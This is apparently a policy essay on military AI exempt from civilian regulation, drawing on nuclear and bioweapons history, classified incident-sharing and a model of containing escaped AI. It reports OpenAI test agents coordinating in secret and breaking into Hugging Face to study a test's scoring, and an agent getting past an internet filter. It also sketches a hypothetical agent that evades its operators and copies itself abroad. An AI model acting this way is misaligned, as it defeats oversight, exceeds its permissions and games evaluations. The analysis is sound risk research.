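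The Hanford site in Washington State produced plutonium. In 1986, under pressure from residents and journalists, the Department of Energy made public about 19,000 pages of Hanford's historical records. They showed that the site had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s and 1950s. One release, in December 1949, was deliberate, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production, and people living downwind did not learn of it for 36 years.

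The department's legal defense failed in a case over the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Documents that became public in 1983 showed that the plant had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury.

### How outside control arrived

Congress passed a hazardous-waste law in 1976, but the Department of Energy claimed that nuclear legislation exempted its weapons plants. The Environmental Protection Agency disagreed, and a Justice Department memorandum (1984) analyzed how far the waste law applied to the plants. Two environmental groups had meanwhile sued, and the state of Tennessee joined them.

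In April 1984 the U.S. District Court for eastern Tennessee ruled against the department in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* (1984). The waste law exempted nuclear activities only where it conflicted with nuclear rules, and the court found no such conflict at Y-12. The plant had also discharged pollutants without permits, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984). Outside control therefore began when a court found that officials had interpreted their exemption too broadly, and this was possible only because a civilian law already covered the same kind of pollution.

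The ruling concerned chemical waste and left the department in charge of nuclear safety. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the easing of the arms race increased pressure for an independent regulator, but some policymakers feared that full regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon's AI chief used the same phrase in 2026 about slowing AI development.

Congress compromised in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its five experts can investigate, issue subpoenas and make recommendations, which the secretary of energy must answer but may reject. The U.S. Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* chapter excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions. Offenhauer, whose history the board commissioned, reports that secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades. This record does not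 show how quickly the department acted, but it suggests that expert advisers can influence officials without the power to give orders, provided the officials have to respond.

Enforcement became stronger in June 1989, when agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats. Its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. A federal court found in 1991 that the Department of Energy was storing waste there without the required permit, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991). In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the department for past violations at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up federal immunity. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed states to fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste law.

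The first major court defeat came 36 years after the advisers' warning, and the 1992 act after 44. By then the Cold War was over and the plants had stopped producing material for new weapons.

### What the cleanup costs

The U.S. Treasury's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Department of Energy's cleanup liability at $538.6 billion on 30 September 2025. The figure excludes cleanup costs at sites for which no feasible method exists. The included costs are also uncertain. The department's auditors withheld approval of the estimates for Hanford and three other locations, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit*.

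The Department of Energy has finished cleanup at 92 of 107 sites, but the rest could take until 2122, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (March 2026). Hanford's waste treatment plant alone is expected to cost $18.5 billion, and finishing the part that handles the most radioactive waste could cost as much as $14 billion more.

Self-regulation did not cause all of this expense. Any plutonium program produces dangerous waste, some of the liability comes from energy research, and the civilian industry has no permanent repository for its spent fuel either. Outside regulation has also added costs. Another GAO report titled *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), published in July, describes how an agreement with regulators kept the department from pursuing a cheaper, technically sound treatment in Idaho. The department spent years on another method before suspending it.

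### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The military supervised its own work there, with no independent regulator. Infection Control Today recounts that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors.

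The military did not tell civilian authorities about the release, according to Dawn. Doctors confirmed anthrax nine days later. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and they burned uninspected supplies at roadblocks. But they also gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people.

Some people probably died because of the delay. Case data in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) show that at least 27 of the 66 people known to have died fell ill ten or more days after the release. With an immediate warning, doctors could have given them antibiotics before they had symptoms.

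The Soviet explanation also misled foreign experts. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented the meat theory in the United States. Meselson and several of his later co-authors thought it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could investigate in the city only in 1992 and 1993.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with relatives, a government list used to compensate families, and notes from 42 autopsies by local pathologists. They identified 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

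The researchers then mapped where the patients had probably spent their days in the week of the release. They had enough information to place 66 of the 77, and 60 of those fell within a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip helped to fix the date, because they had attended military reserve classes inside it starting on 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely did so during the rest of the month. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Contaminated meat could not easily explain a pattern of cases that matched the wind so closely.

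This evidence established where and when the spores escaped, but not why. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet program, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter and noticed soon afterward. If he was right, the facility quickly fixed the equipment while the state did not give the city's doctors the information they needed.

The state took 13 years to admit the cause. In May 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work was responsible. His statement followed the collapse of the Soviet Union and questions from local doctors and journalists. Even then, the head of his disarmament committee publicly doubted that the anthrax had come from the military facility.

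### Why Naval Reactors has done better

Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The reactors on its ships do not need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The office says that its ships have traveled more than 170 million miles without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Some host countries, including Japan, monitor the water when these ships visit, which provides a partial independent check on this claim.

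Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program from the late 1940s until 1982, insisted on thorough training, close direction of contractors and strict written standards that the systems' designers had helped draft. Many of the office's engineers stay for most of their careers. Its director serves eight years, much longer than most senior officers hold a post, under rules that President Reagan set in 1982 and Congress later made law.

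The director's representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters and can stop unsafe work. The office also examines ships' crews, and a crew that fails may have to stop operating its reactor until the crew improves.

Naval Reactors designs the reactors it regulates and oversees them until disposal. It is therefore not an independent regulator in the usual sense, but holding all these roles makes it harder for the office to pass a problem on to someone else. Outside experts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have some influence because they review new naval reactor designs, although their advice does not bind the Navy.

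The program has had failures. Sailors at a reactor training site in South Carolina cheated on qualification exams for about seven years before one of them reported it in 2014. The office also had an estimated $6.5 billion liability for cleaning up its contaminated facilities at four sites in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. That is just over 1 percent of the department's total, but the weapons complex was so much larger that the comparison is weak evidence of how careful each program was.

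Offenhauer reports that the NRC and the power industry copied the exempt Navy program's practices after Three Mile Island. Crawford, who led the critical 1981 review of the Department of Energy's reactors, had worked for Rickover for ten years. The department therefore had a good safety model in its own organization but did not apply it to the weapons plants until outsiders forced changes.

### What separates the good case from the bad ones

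| | Weapons plants before 1984 | Soviet biological weapons program | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of safety staff | Mostly advisory | Unknown | Can stop work |
| People a failure would harm first | Workers and neighbors, often years later | Workers and city residents | The ship's crew |
| Effect of poor safety on the mission | Small for decades | Small, if the work stayed secret | A ship may be unable to sail |
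| Outside technical review | Advice, which became rarer after 1974 | None known | Advice on new designs |

Naval Reactors did better than the other two programs. The clearest differences are that the Navy's safety staff could halt work and that a reactor failure would quickly harm the Navy itself, whereas the weapons plants could meet their production targets while waste leaked into the ground. Secrecy alone does not explain the gap, because all three programs were secretive. Technical skill does not explain it either, because the weapons plants employed some of the country's best scientists.

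Military AI could give commanders reason to fix some safety problems and neglect others. A commander whose AI agent crashes a network loses something useful and so has good reason to fix the agent. An agent that does its job well while secretly collecting passwords doesn't hinder the commander at first, much as leaking waste didn't hinder the weapons plants. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is understaffed and was not set up to stop projects, which makes it more like the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers than like Naval Reactors.

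### How far the comparison extends to AI

These three cases disprove the claims that exemption always leaves danger uncorrected and that an expert agency always corrects itself. They can't be used to estimate how often exempt programs fail. Even if someone had drawn the three at random and found two failures, the failure rate could be between about 9 and 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. These cases are also well known because their records were unusually bad or good, so they leave out programs that successfully hid their failures or worked safely without attracting attention.

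AI differs from all three hazards in how easily problems can be found and corrected. Plutonium and anthrax do not conceal themselves, so the main obstacle to correction was people who kept quiet. An AI agent could hide its behavior from the program's own staff, and then even honest managers would have nothing to report. But operators can record an agent's actions and may be able to shut it down in minutes, while contaminated groundwater can take decades to clean.

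Naval Reactors would also be hard to copy in full. Within a few years, a military could create long-term posts for AI safety staff and give them the power to stop work. But the Navy's engineers oversee a small number of reactor designs that stay in service for decades, whereas AI safety staff may get a new model every few weeks.

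## Classification as a barrier to learning from AI failures

Safety staff with the power to stop work still need to know what has gone wrong in similar systems elsewhere. Exempt programs rarely publish their failures, so they can learn from one another only if they share this information through classified channels. For civilian developers to learn from these failures, some of the information has to leave those channels.

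### How a failure becomes a lesson

First, someone has to notice that a system has failed and report it. Investigators then have to find the cause and share it with people who run similar systems, and those people have to change something.

Secrecy makes failures harder to notice when the person reading an AI's conclusion cannot see the evidence behind it. But people also miss errors when they are free to check the evidence. Wharton business school research described in Defense One (2026) found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinizing the results, and rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

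An employee who notices a failure in a special access program is not allowed to describe it to anyone outside the program, including a safety office whose staff lack access. The same restriction limits the reports that state laws require civilian developers to file. The company that trained a model is often best placed to help investigators explain its behavior, but only engineers with clearances could read the logs.

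Classification probably hinders sharing most, because the need-to-know rule leaves investigators to decide whom to warn. Someone who finds a flaw in a commercial model may not know which other programs use the model, because those programs are also secret. Staff in those programs cannot ask about an incident they have never heard of. After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, workers apparently found the missing filter quickly, but nobody warned the city's doctors.

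Even a warning that arrives may be useless if officials have removed every classified detail, because the recipients may learn only that they should check AI output carefully.

One weak step limits the whole process. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. Then 59 percent of failures lead to a change elsewhere. If secrecy cuts the sharing step's success rate to 20 percent, that share falls to 13 percent, and making the other four steps perfect would raise it only to 20 percent.

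### Why people keep failures to themselves

Classification is only one reason findings about AI failures go unshared, and each reason needs a different remedy. Officials can declassify a finding or write a version without the secret parts, but neither step addresses need-to-know limits, which keep a finding from people who already have the right clearance. A standing list of recipients would help more with those limits, because the investigator would no longer have to guess who needs the warning.

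Legal privilege can help people learn from accidents. After a serious crash, the US armed forces usually hold two inquiries. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and uses their statements only to prevent further accidents, while a separate legal investigation collects evidence that families and courts can see. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements from a safety inquiry into an accident that had badly injured a pilot. The Air Force was concerned that disclosure would make witnesses less frank in future inquiries, not that it would reveal military secrets.

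Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether they obey. In *Reynolds*, the case that established the state secrets privilege, the Air Force refused to give three widows its report on a 1948 bomber crash, on the grounds that the plane had been testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described missing heat shields and other maintenance failures but contained little about the equipment. Even then, people disagreed about why the Air Force had withheld it. The families claimed fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2005, reasoning that details about the bomber itself might have been sensitive at the time.

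### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was wrong, and officials found out in time. The public learned of this near miss on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

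Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

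The second step may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points out that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders who might have doubted a chatbot's answer received the kind of document they used every day. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

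The chatbot gave a false answer and people trusted it. This was not loss of control, and CNN also distinguished it from AI "going out of control". The incident shows how little outsiders can learn from a serious AI failure in classified work.

Every later account relies on CNN's four unnamed sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Much therefore remains unconfirmed:

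- CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so nobody outside can tell whether the chatbot confused two similar materials or invented the cargo.
- The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* relays. If so, civilian users could face the same flaw.
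- TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report passed before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had made a mistake.
- Similar errors may have happened before. Ynetnews attributes this claim to one source, while The Maritime Executive attributes it to CNN's sources in general.
- None of these accounts describes what the military changed afterward, or whether anyone told the chatbot's developer.

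Without an official account, details also shift in retelling. TechRadar's headline has "nuclear arms" aboard the ship, where CNN's sources spoke of components.

In this case someone noticed the error, though very late, and someone traced it to the chatbot. The later steps are less certain. If comparable errors had happened before, the lessons had either not reached this analyst or not changed how the analyst worked. Officials also told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it, and that units use different tools under inconsistent safety standards. The military may have sent a classified warning within days, but the public has no way to know.

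Secrecy kept the failure from everyone else for months, though it did not obviously cause the mistake. Veteran intelligence officers blamed pressure to produce reports quickly and said that younger analysts may trust the tools too readily. If the chatbot was commercial, its developer would need the analyst's questions and at least some of the source material, which was partly classified, to reproduce the error.

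Even public discussion in China relied on CNN, which was the source of the facts in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the newspaper that military AI becomes risky when speed takes precedence over verification. His advice is sensible, but he could have given it without knowing anything about this incident.

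### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders learned far more about the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that people cannot trust.

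METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack, and METR judged that its main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers. Other developers can act on such findings, for example by checking whether their own test agents can leave messages for one another.

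| | Chinese ship | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| When the public learned | Months later | Three days after the attack, with full reports in about six weeks |
| Who gave the account | Four unnamed sources, through CNN | The victim, the developer and two outside groups |
| Which AI was involved | Unknown | OpenAI's agents |
| What the AI did | Misidentified a cargo, for unknown reasons | Exchanged messages, coordinated and broke in, apparently to study the scoring |
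| How people found out | Officials rechecked the intelligence before the boarding | The victim disclosed an attack, and OpenAI traced it |
| What changed | Unknown | OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks |

Military secrecy is only part of the difference between military and civilian disclosure. Hugging Face, an outside victim with its own reasons to speak up, disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it. An agent that misbehaved on an air-gapped military network would probably have no outside victim. OpenAI has also been less open about other failures, if California's attorney general is right that it has not answered detailed questions about at least 80 of them.

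Publishing the reports did not stop similar failures either. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. Other people can learn from an open report, but someone still has to make the changes needed to prevent another failure.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

Agencies also fail to learn when secrecy is not the obstacle. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Department of Defense and three mainly civilian agencies: Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles government purchasing. The White House budget office had told agencies to use an online repository run by the GSA to share what they knew about buying AI. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons to share, and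 officials said their agencies' policies did not require it.

The Department of Veterans Affairs bought a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicide risk. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because the improvement over existing methods did not justify the cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

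Staff at Homeland Security's disaster agency found that a model for assessing damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They reported the problem to the supplier but left no record of it for colleagues who might use the same contract.

These two cases are a useful comparison for the military because GAO attributes the missing lessons to something other than classification. Declassification would not help anyone learn from a failure that nobody had recorded.

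Managers of the Department of Defense's Maven targeting program learned from their own mistakes. To move quickly, they had started the program without well-defined requirements, and then found they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. But officials at every agency the Government Accountability Office selected for review said they had been left to figure out AI purchasing on their own, so the lessons from Maven had apparently not spread far.

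GAO's finding is more about contract terms, testing and prices than accidents, and the 13 purchases it reviewed do not represent all government AI. The Department of Defense agreed to change its policies. If it does, lessons from unclassified purchases could go into the GSA's repository, but details of a failure on a classified network would need a separate, classified collection.

### Secret agencies and opaque models

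Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House legal adviser, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes the problem of secrecy worse. National-security agencies are already a black box to the public, and AI models add a second one because even their users cannot see how they reach a result. Congress, courts and inspectors general normally examine classified material on the public's behalf. When an agency relies on AI, these overseers may get full access and still not understand why the system acted as it did.

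Before chatbots, an investigator could ask an analyst why she thought a ship carried nuclear components, and she could point to a document. A chatbot can also give reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer. Deeks calls the combination of government secrecy and AI opacity a "double black box". A security clearance gives an investigator access to the classified records, but it doesn't show how the chatbot reached its answer.

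The second box, the opacity of the model itself, does not prevent all learning from failures, however. The officials who prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship did not need to understand how the chatbot worked, because they could compare its claim with the underlying intelligence. METR learned a great deal from the messages the agents had left. Good logs and links to sources can make many failures traceable even if the model stays opaque. They help less with an agent that hides its actions, since its logs may be misleading.

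Deeks has suggested that Congress could regulate the riskiest national-security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, by requiring the president's approval and notice to a small group of legislators. Those legislators would then know that a dangerous system exists before it fails, but the arrangement would not provide a way to share lessons between programs.

### What secrecy protects

Defenders of secrecy can reply that disclosing details about a failure is sometimes dangerous. If a rival learned which open sources had misled the analyst's chatbot, it could plant similar ones to provoke or prevent a boarding. A complete account of how AI agents broke into a company could also help other attackers.

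The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the US nuclear arsenal, has shown that an agency can use secret knowledge to help an AI company without making it public. Since 2024 its experts have tested Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. They also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs to look for in users' conversations, which the company used to build a filter without having to publish any weapons secrets. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had correctly classified 96 percent of the conversations in a preliminary test. Those conversations were artificial, so the filter may do worse with real users.

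Officials could treat failures the same way. They could have published a useful notice about the Chinese ship without naming it or describing the intercepted signals. The notice could have explained that a chatbot merged several sources without showing which ones supported its conclusion, if that is what happened, and that a check against the original intelligence caught the error.

But someone has to be willing to write such a notice. The nuclear experts and Anthropic both wanted the filter, while a command whose analyst nearly caused a clash with China has much less reason to disclose the incident.

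### How closed communities learn

Armed forces can also learn without telling the public anything, and military aviation is the best evidence that they do. The US Air Force had dozens of major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the late 1940s, and has usually had one or two in recent decades. Better aircraft and training explain much of the improvement, but safety boards also circulate their findings to units that fly the same aircraft, and the promise of confidentiality encourages crews to admit mistakes.

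The military's closed approach to learning from accidents has failed in aviation too. In 2020 the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety counted more than 6,000 mishaps between 2013 and 2018, which killed 198 people, and criticized inconsistent safety data across the services. Congress later created a Joint Safety Council to improve coordination.

An Air Force V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 after a gearbox failed, killing all eight people aboard. The public investigation found that the office in charge of the aircraft had not adequately passed on earlier safety assessments to the services. Classification was not the main obstacle, since the people who needed the warning flew the same aircraft and worked for the same department.

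Learning from failures will probably be harder with AI than with aviation. A crash leaves wreckage and forces an inquiry, while a chatbot's error may look like an ordinary sentence in a report. Squadrons fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so they know which warnings concern them, but a military unit may use an AI tool without knowing which company's model it runs on. Staff with relevant expertise are also scarce. KJZZ reports that officials told GAO it would help them to have better access to people who know the department's AI guidelines.

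No published US rule clearly requires a safety board to investigate an AI near miss that causes no injury or damage. The armed forces could copy aviation's practice of running two investigations, a confidential one to inform other users and another for the record. In a confidential investigation of the Chinese ship incident, the analyst could have explained without fear of punishment why the chatbot's answer looked convincing.

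### Cleared evaluators and a classified incident channel

Governments could also connect classified and civilian AI work through people who do both. The UK AI Security Institute works with the country's defence and intelligence agencies and employs staff with security clearances. Its American counterpart set up a task force in November 2024 to test AI models for national-security risks, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

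Both arrangements show that cleared evaluators can work with commercial developers, but so far their public work has mainly applied government expertise to the companies' models. There is no public evidence that either institute has investigated a failure in a classified deployment, which would require an invitation from the military. An institute that did so could tell the developer about a flaw without revealing the operation that exposed it.

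A standing channel for incident reports would not depend on invitations, and the Department of Defense already runs one for cyberattacks. Contractors have 72 hours to report intrusions that affect sensitive defense information, and the department's cyber crime center passes warnings to other participating companies without naming the victim. An AI version could collect reports from military units as well as suppliers, remove mission details, and alert every program that uses the same model. The existing channel suggests that companies will report failures if their contracts require it and the government protects their identities. But it covers intrusions into contractors' networks, so it does not show that military units would report their own mistakes.

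The people running an AI channel would also have to decide when to warn civilian developers. Several US agencies already make similar decisions about ordinary software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, choosing whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review.

The remaining few can matter a great deal. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and had warned the company only after someone stole its hacking tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers that lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals.

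Agencies might treat some AI flaws the same way. A trick that lets an outsider take over an AI agent would be valuable to the NSA if a rival's military used the same model. But an outsider gains little from a model's tendency to deceive its operators unless they can steer the deception, and that tendency puts every American agency that uses the model at risk. The failures most relevant to loss of control may therefore be among the easier ones for an intelligence agency to disclose.

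## Whether one uncorrected program would be enough

The last premise of the argument is that if an exempt program overlooks a flaw and its AI agent escapes, defenses outside the program might not stop the agent. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites researchers who think a single organization could permanently disempower humanity by deploying one highly capable AI with the wrong goals. In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight imagines a careful developer who builds a harmless AI and a sloppy neighbor who then builds one that kills everyone. The careful developer's AI does nothing to prevent this. Whether it could prevent it depends partly on what kind of public good AI safety is.

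### Weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of what everyone contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two rules, under which the smallest or the largest contribution sets the amount. Economist Scott Barrett gives an example of each rule in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds parts of AI safety that fit each of the three.

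| Rule | Amount everyone gets | Barrett's example | Part of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Shared standards for assessing models |
| Weakest link | The smallest x | Eradicating smallpox | Preventing unsafe development anywhere |
| Best shot | The largest x | Deflecting an asteroid | A research breakthrough that every developer can use |

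The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett notes that the disease would still exist if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and he doubts that the world could repeat that success after that. A secret military program would be a similar obstacle because outsiders could not get in to help.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than other public goods. A landowner who neglects his stretch of a dike floods his own land as well as his neighbors', so he cannot rely on their work to protect him. But if one stretch stays low, the neighbors gain nothing by raising theirs.

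AI risk depends on every developer, not only the least safe one. In the formula for combined risk, each developer's failure is a separate route to catastrophe, so making a careful developer safer helps even if the exempt program never improves. AI safety is what Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call a "weaker-link" good, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

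### The containment factor

The formula can also allow for outside defenses. Let p be the chance that the exempt program seriously loses control of an AI in a given year, and let c be the chance that such a failure becomes a catastrophe despite everyone else's defenses. If p_i is civilian developer i's chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is:

1 − (1 − c × p) × ∏(1 − p_i)

The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with p at 1 percent and five regulated developers at 0.2 percent each.

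| c | Exempt program's risk of catastrophe | Total risk | Program's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.99% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.49% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.19% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.05% | 1.05% | 5% |

These totals assume that outside defenses work only against the exempt program's AI. Defenses that stop a military agent would probably stop many civilian ones too. If the civilian figures also described failures that defenders could contain, and c were 0.2 for all six actors, the total would fall to 0.40 percent. The exempt program would again account for half of it, because its share falls only if its failures are easier to contain than the other actors' failures.

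Nobody has measured c. The best evidence would come from releasing an agent of known ability into a sealed copy of real networks and recording how often and how quickly defenders remove it.

Real incidents are weaker evidence, because the premise concerns more capable agents that would resist removal. None of the 80 or more losses of control that California's attorney general alleges at OpenAI became a catastrophe. If they had been fair trials of such agents, c would be below about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

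An acceptable value of c might have to be very low. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They want states to stay close to that standard with AI. A program with a 1 percent risk of losing control would meet it only if c were 0.0003 or less, so defenders would have to contain at least 9,997 of every 10,000 failures.

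### The same escape from two programs

Suppose a military takes a model six months behind the best commercial ones and trains it as an agent to break into foreign networks. The agent has the wrong goals, evades its operators and copies itself to a server abroad. Suppose also that stronger, well-corrected AI systems already defend most banks, cloud providers and government networks. They have fixed most of the flaws the agent can exploit, and cloud providers can cut off its computing power once they notice it.

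The agent would be most effective against neglected systems. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run for years on software with known flaws, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. The agent might black out a region and kill people before defenders removed it, but the world would recover.

Defenders would also have to obey the law. Barten and Martin (2025) explain in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that a security company's AI may have little authority outside its clients' servers, that police cannot act abroad, and that an army that does so risks a war. Secrecy would hinder defenders further, because the program could not describe the agent's methods and weaknesses to them without revealing its own work. Defenders who found the agent might also mistake it for an authorized spying operation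 and leave the response to diplomats.

If the secret program is ahead of everyone else, its agent can use flaws nobody else has found, and it may be able to fool the weaker systems that monitor networks. It could acquire money and computing power in several countries before anyone noticed it had escaped.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders would still have a chance. If the world's strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. Defenders could manage with a weaker AI as long as it was good enough to protect people in time. This argument assumes that they start early enough, but if the leading program were secret, they would not know how close the danger was.

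Byrnes (*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, 2022) expects defenders to fail in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust even a well-behaved AI with the powers it would need. Seth Herd, another writer on AI safety, commented on Barten and Martin's article that such defenses could hold off artificial general intelligence for months or years. He does not expect them to stop an AI that plans and invents at a superhuman level.

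The available evidence suggests something between these two cases, with the military having roughly the same models as everyone else. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites an unnamed defense official who said the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A military that buys its models this way is unlikely to be far ahead of the companies that sell them.

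Even a real lead might be short. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But an agent would need to escape only once during the lead. A government could also create a longer lead by taking over the leading companies for a national project. The strongest potential defenders would then be part of the exempt program.

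### What else would raise or lower c

Barten and Martin argue that defenses must hold in every domain where a win would be sufficient for a takeover, because an attacker needs to win in only one. They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, though they call these ratings speculative. Hendrycks and colleagues agree about biology, because an engineered pathogen spreads by itself while a treatment takes time to develop. An agent that could get someone to make such a pathogen would therefore have a much higher c than one that could only damage computers.

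Military work can also give an agent access that a civilian agent would lack. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the US government was testing whether Mythos, an Anthropic model, could hack into highly protected foreign networks. An agent that escaped during such an operation might already be inside a rival's systems, and the rival could mistake its actions for an attack ordered by Washington. This could lead to war, even if technicians removed the agent within days.

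Theft would also raise c. If another state or a criminal group stole the model, as thieves stole an NSA tool for hacking Windows, the program could no longer end the danger by shutting down its own copy.

Isolation lowers c for an agent on an air-gapped network, but not for an offensive cyber agent, whose job is to enter other people's networks.

The effect of shared safety training is less clear. If the military's agent is a version of a commercial model, some of its training against harmful behavior may survive and limit what it does after an escape. But defenders may be using the same model, with the same blind spots. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that combining safety techniques helps more when they fail under different conditions. Defenders would therefore be safer if they used models from several companies.

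### Deterring rival AI projects

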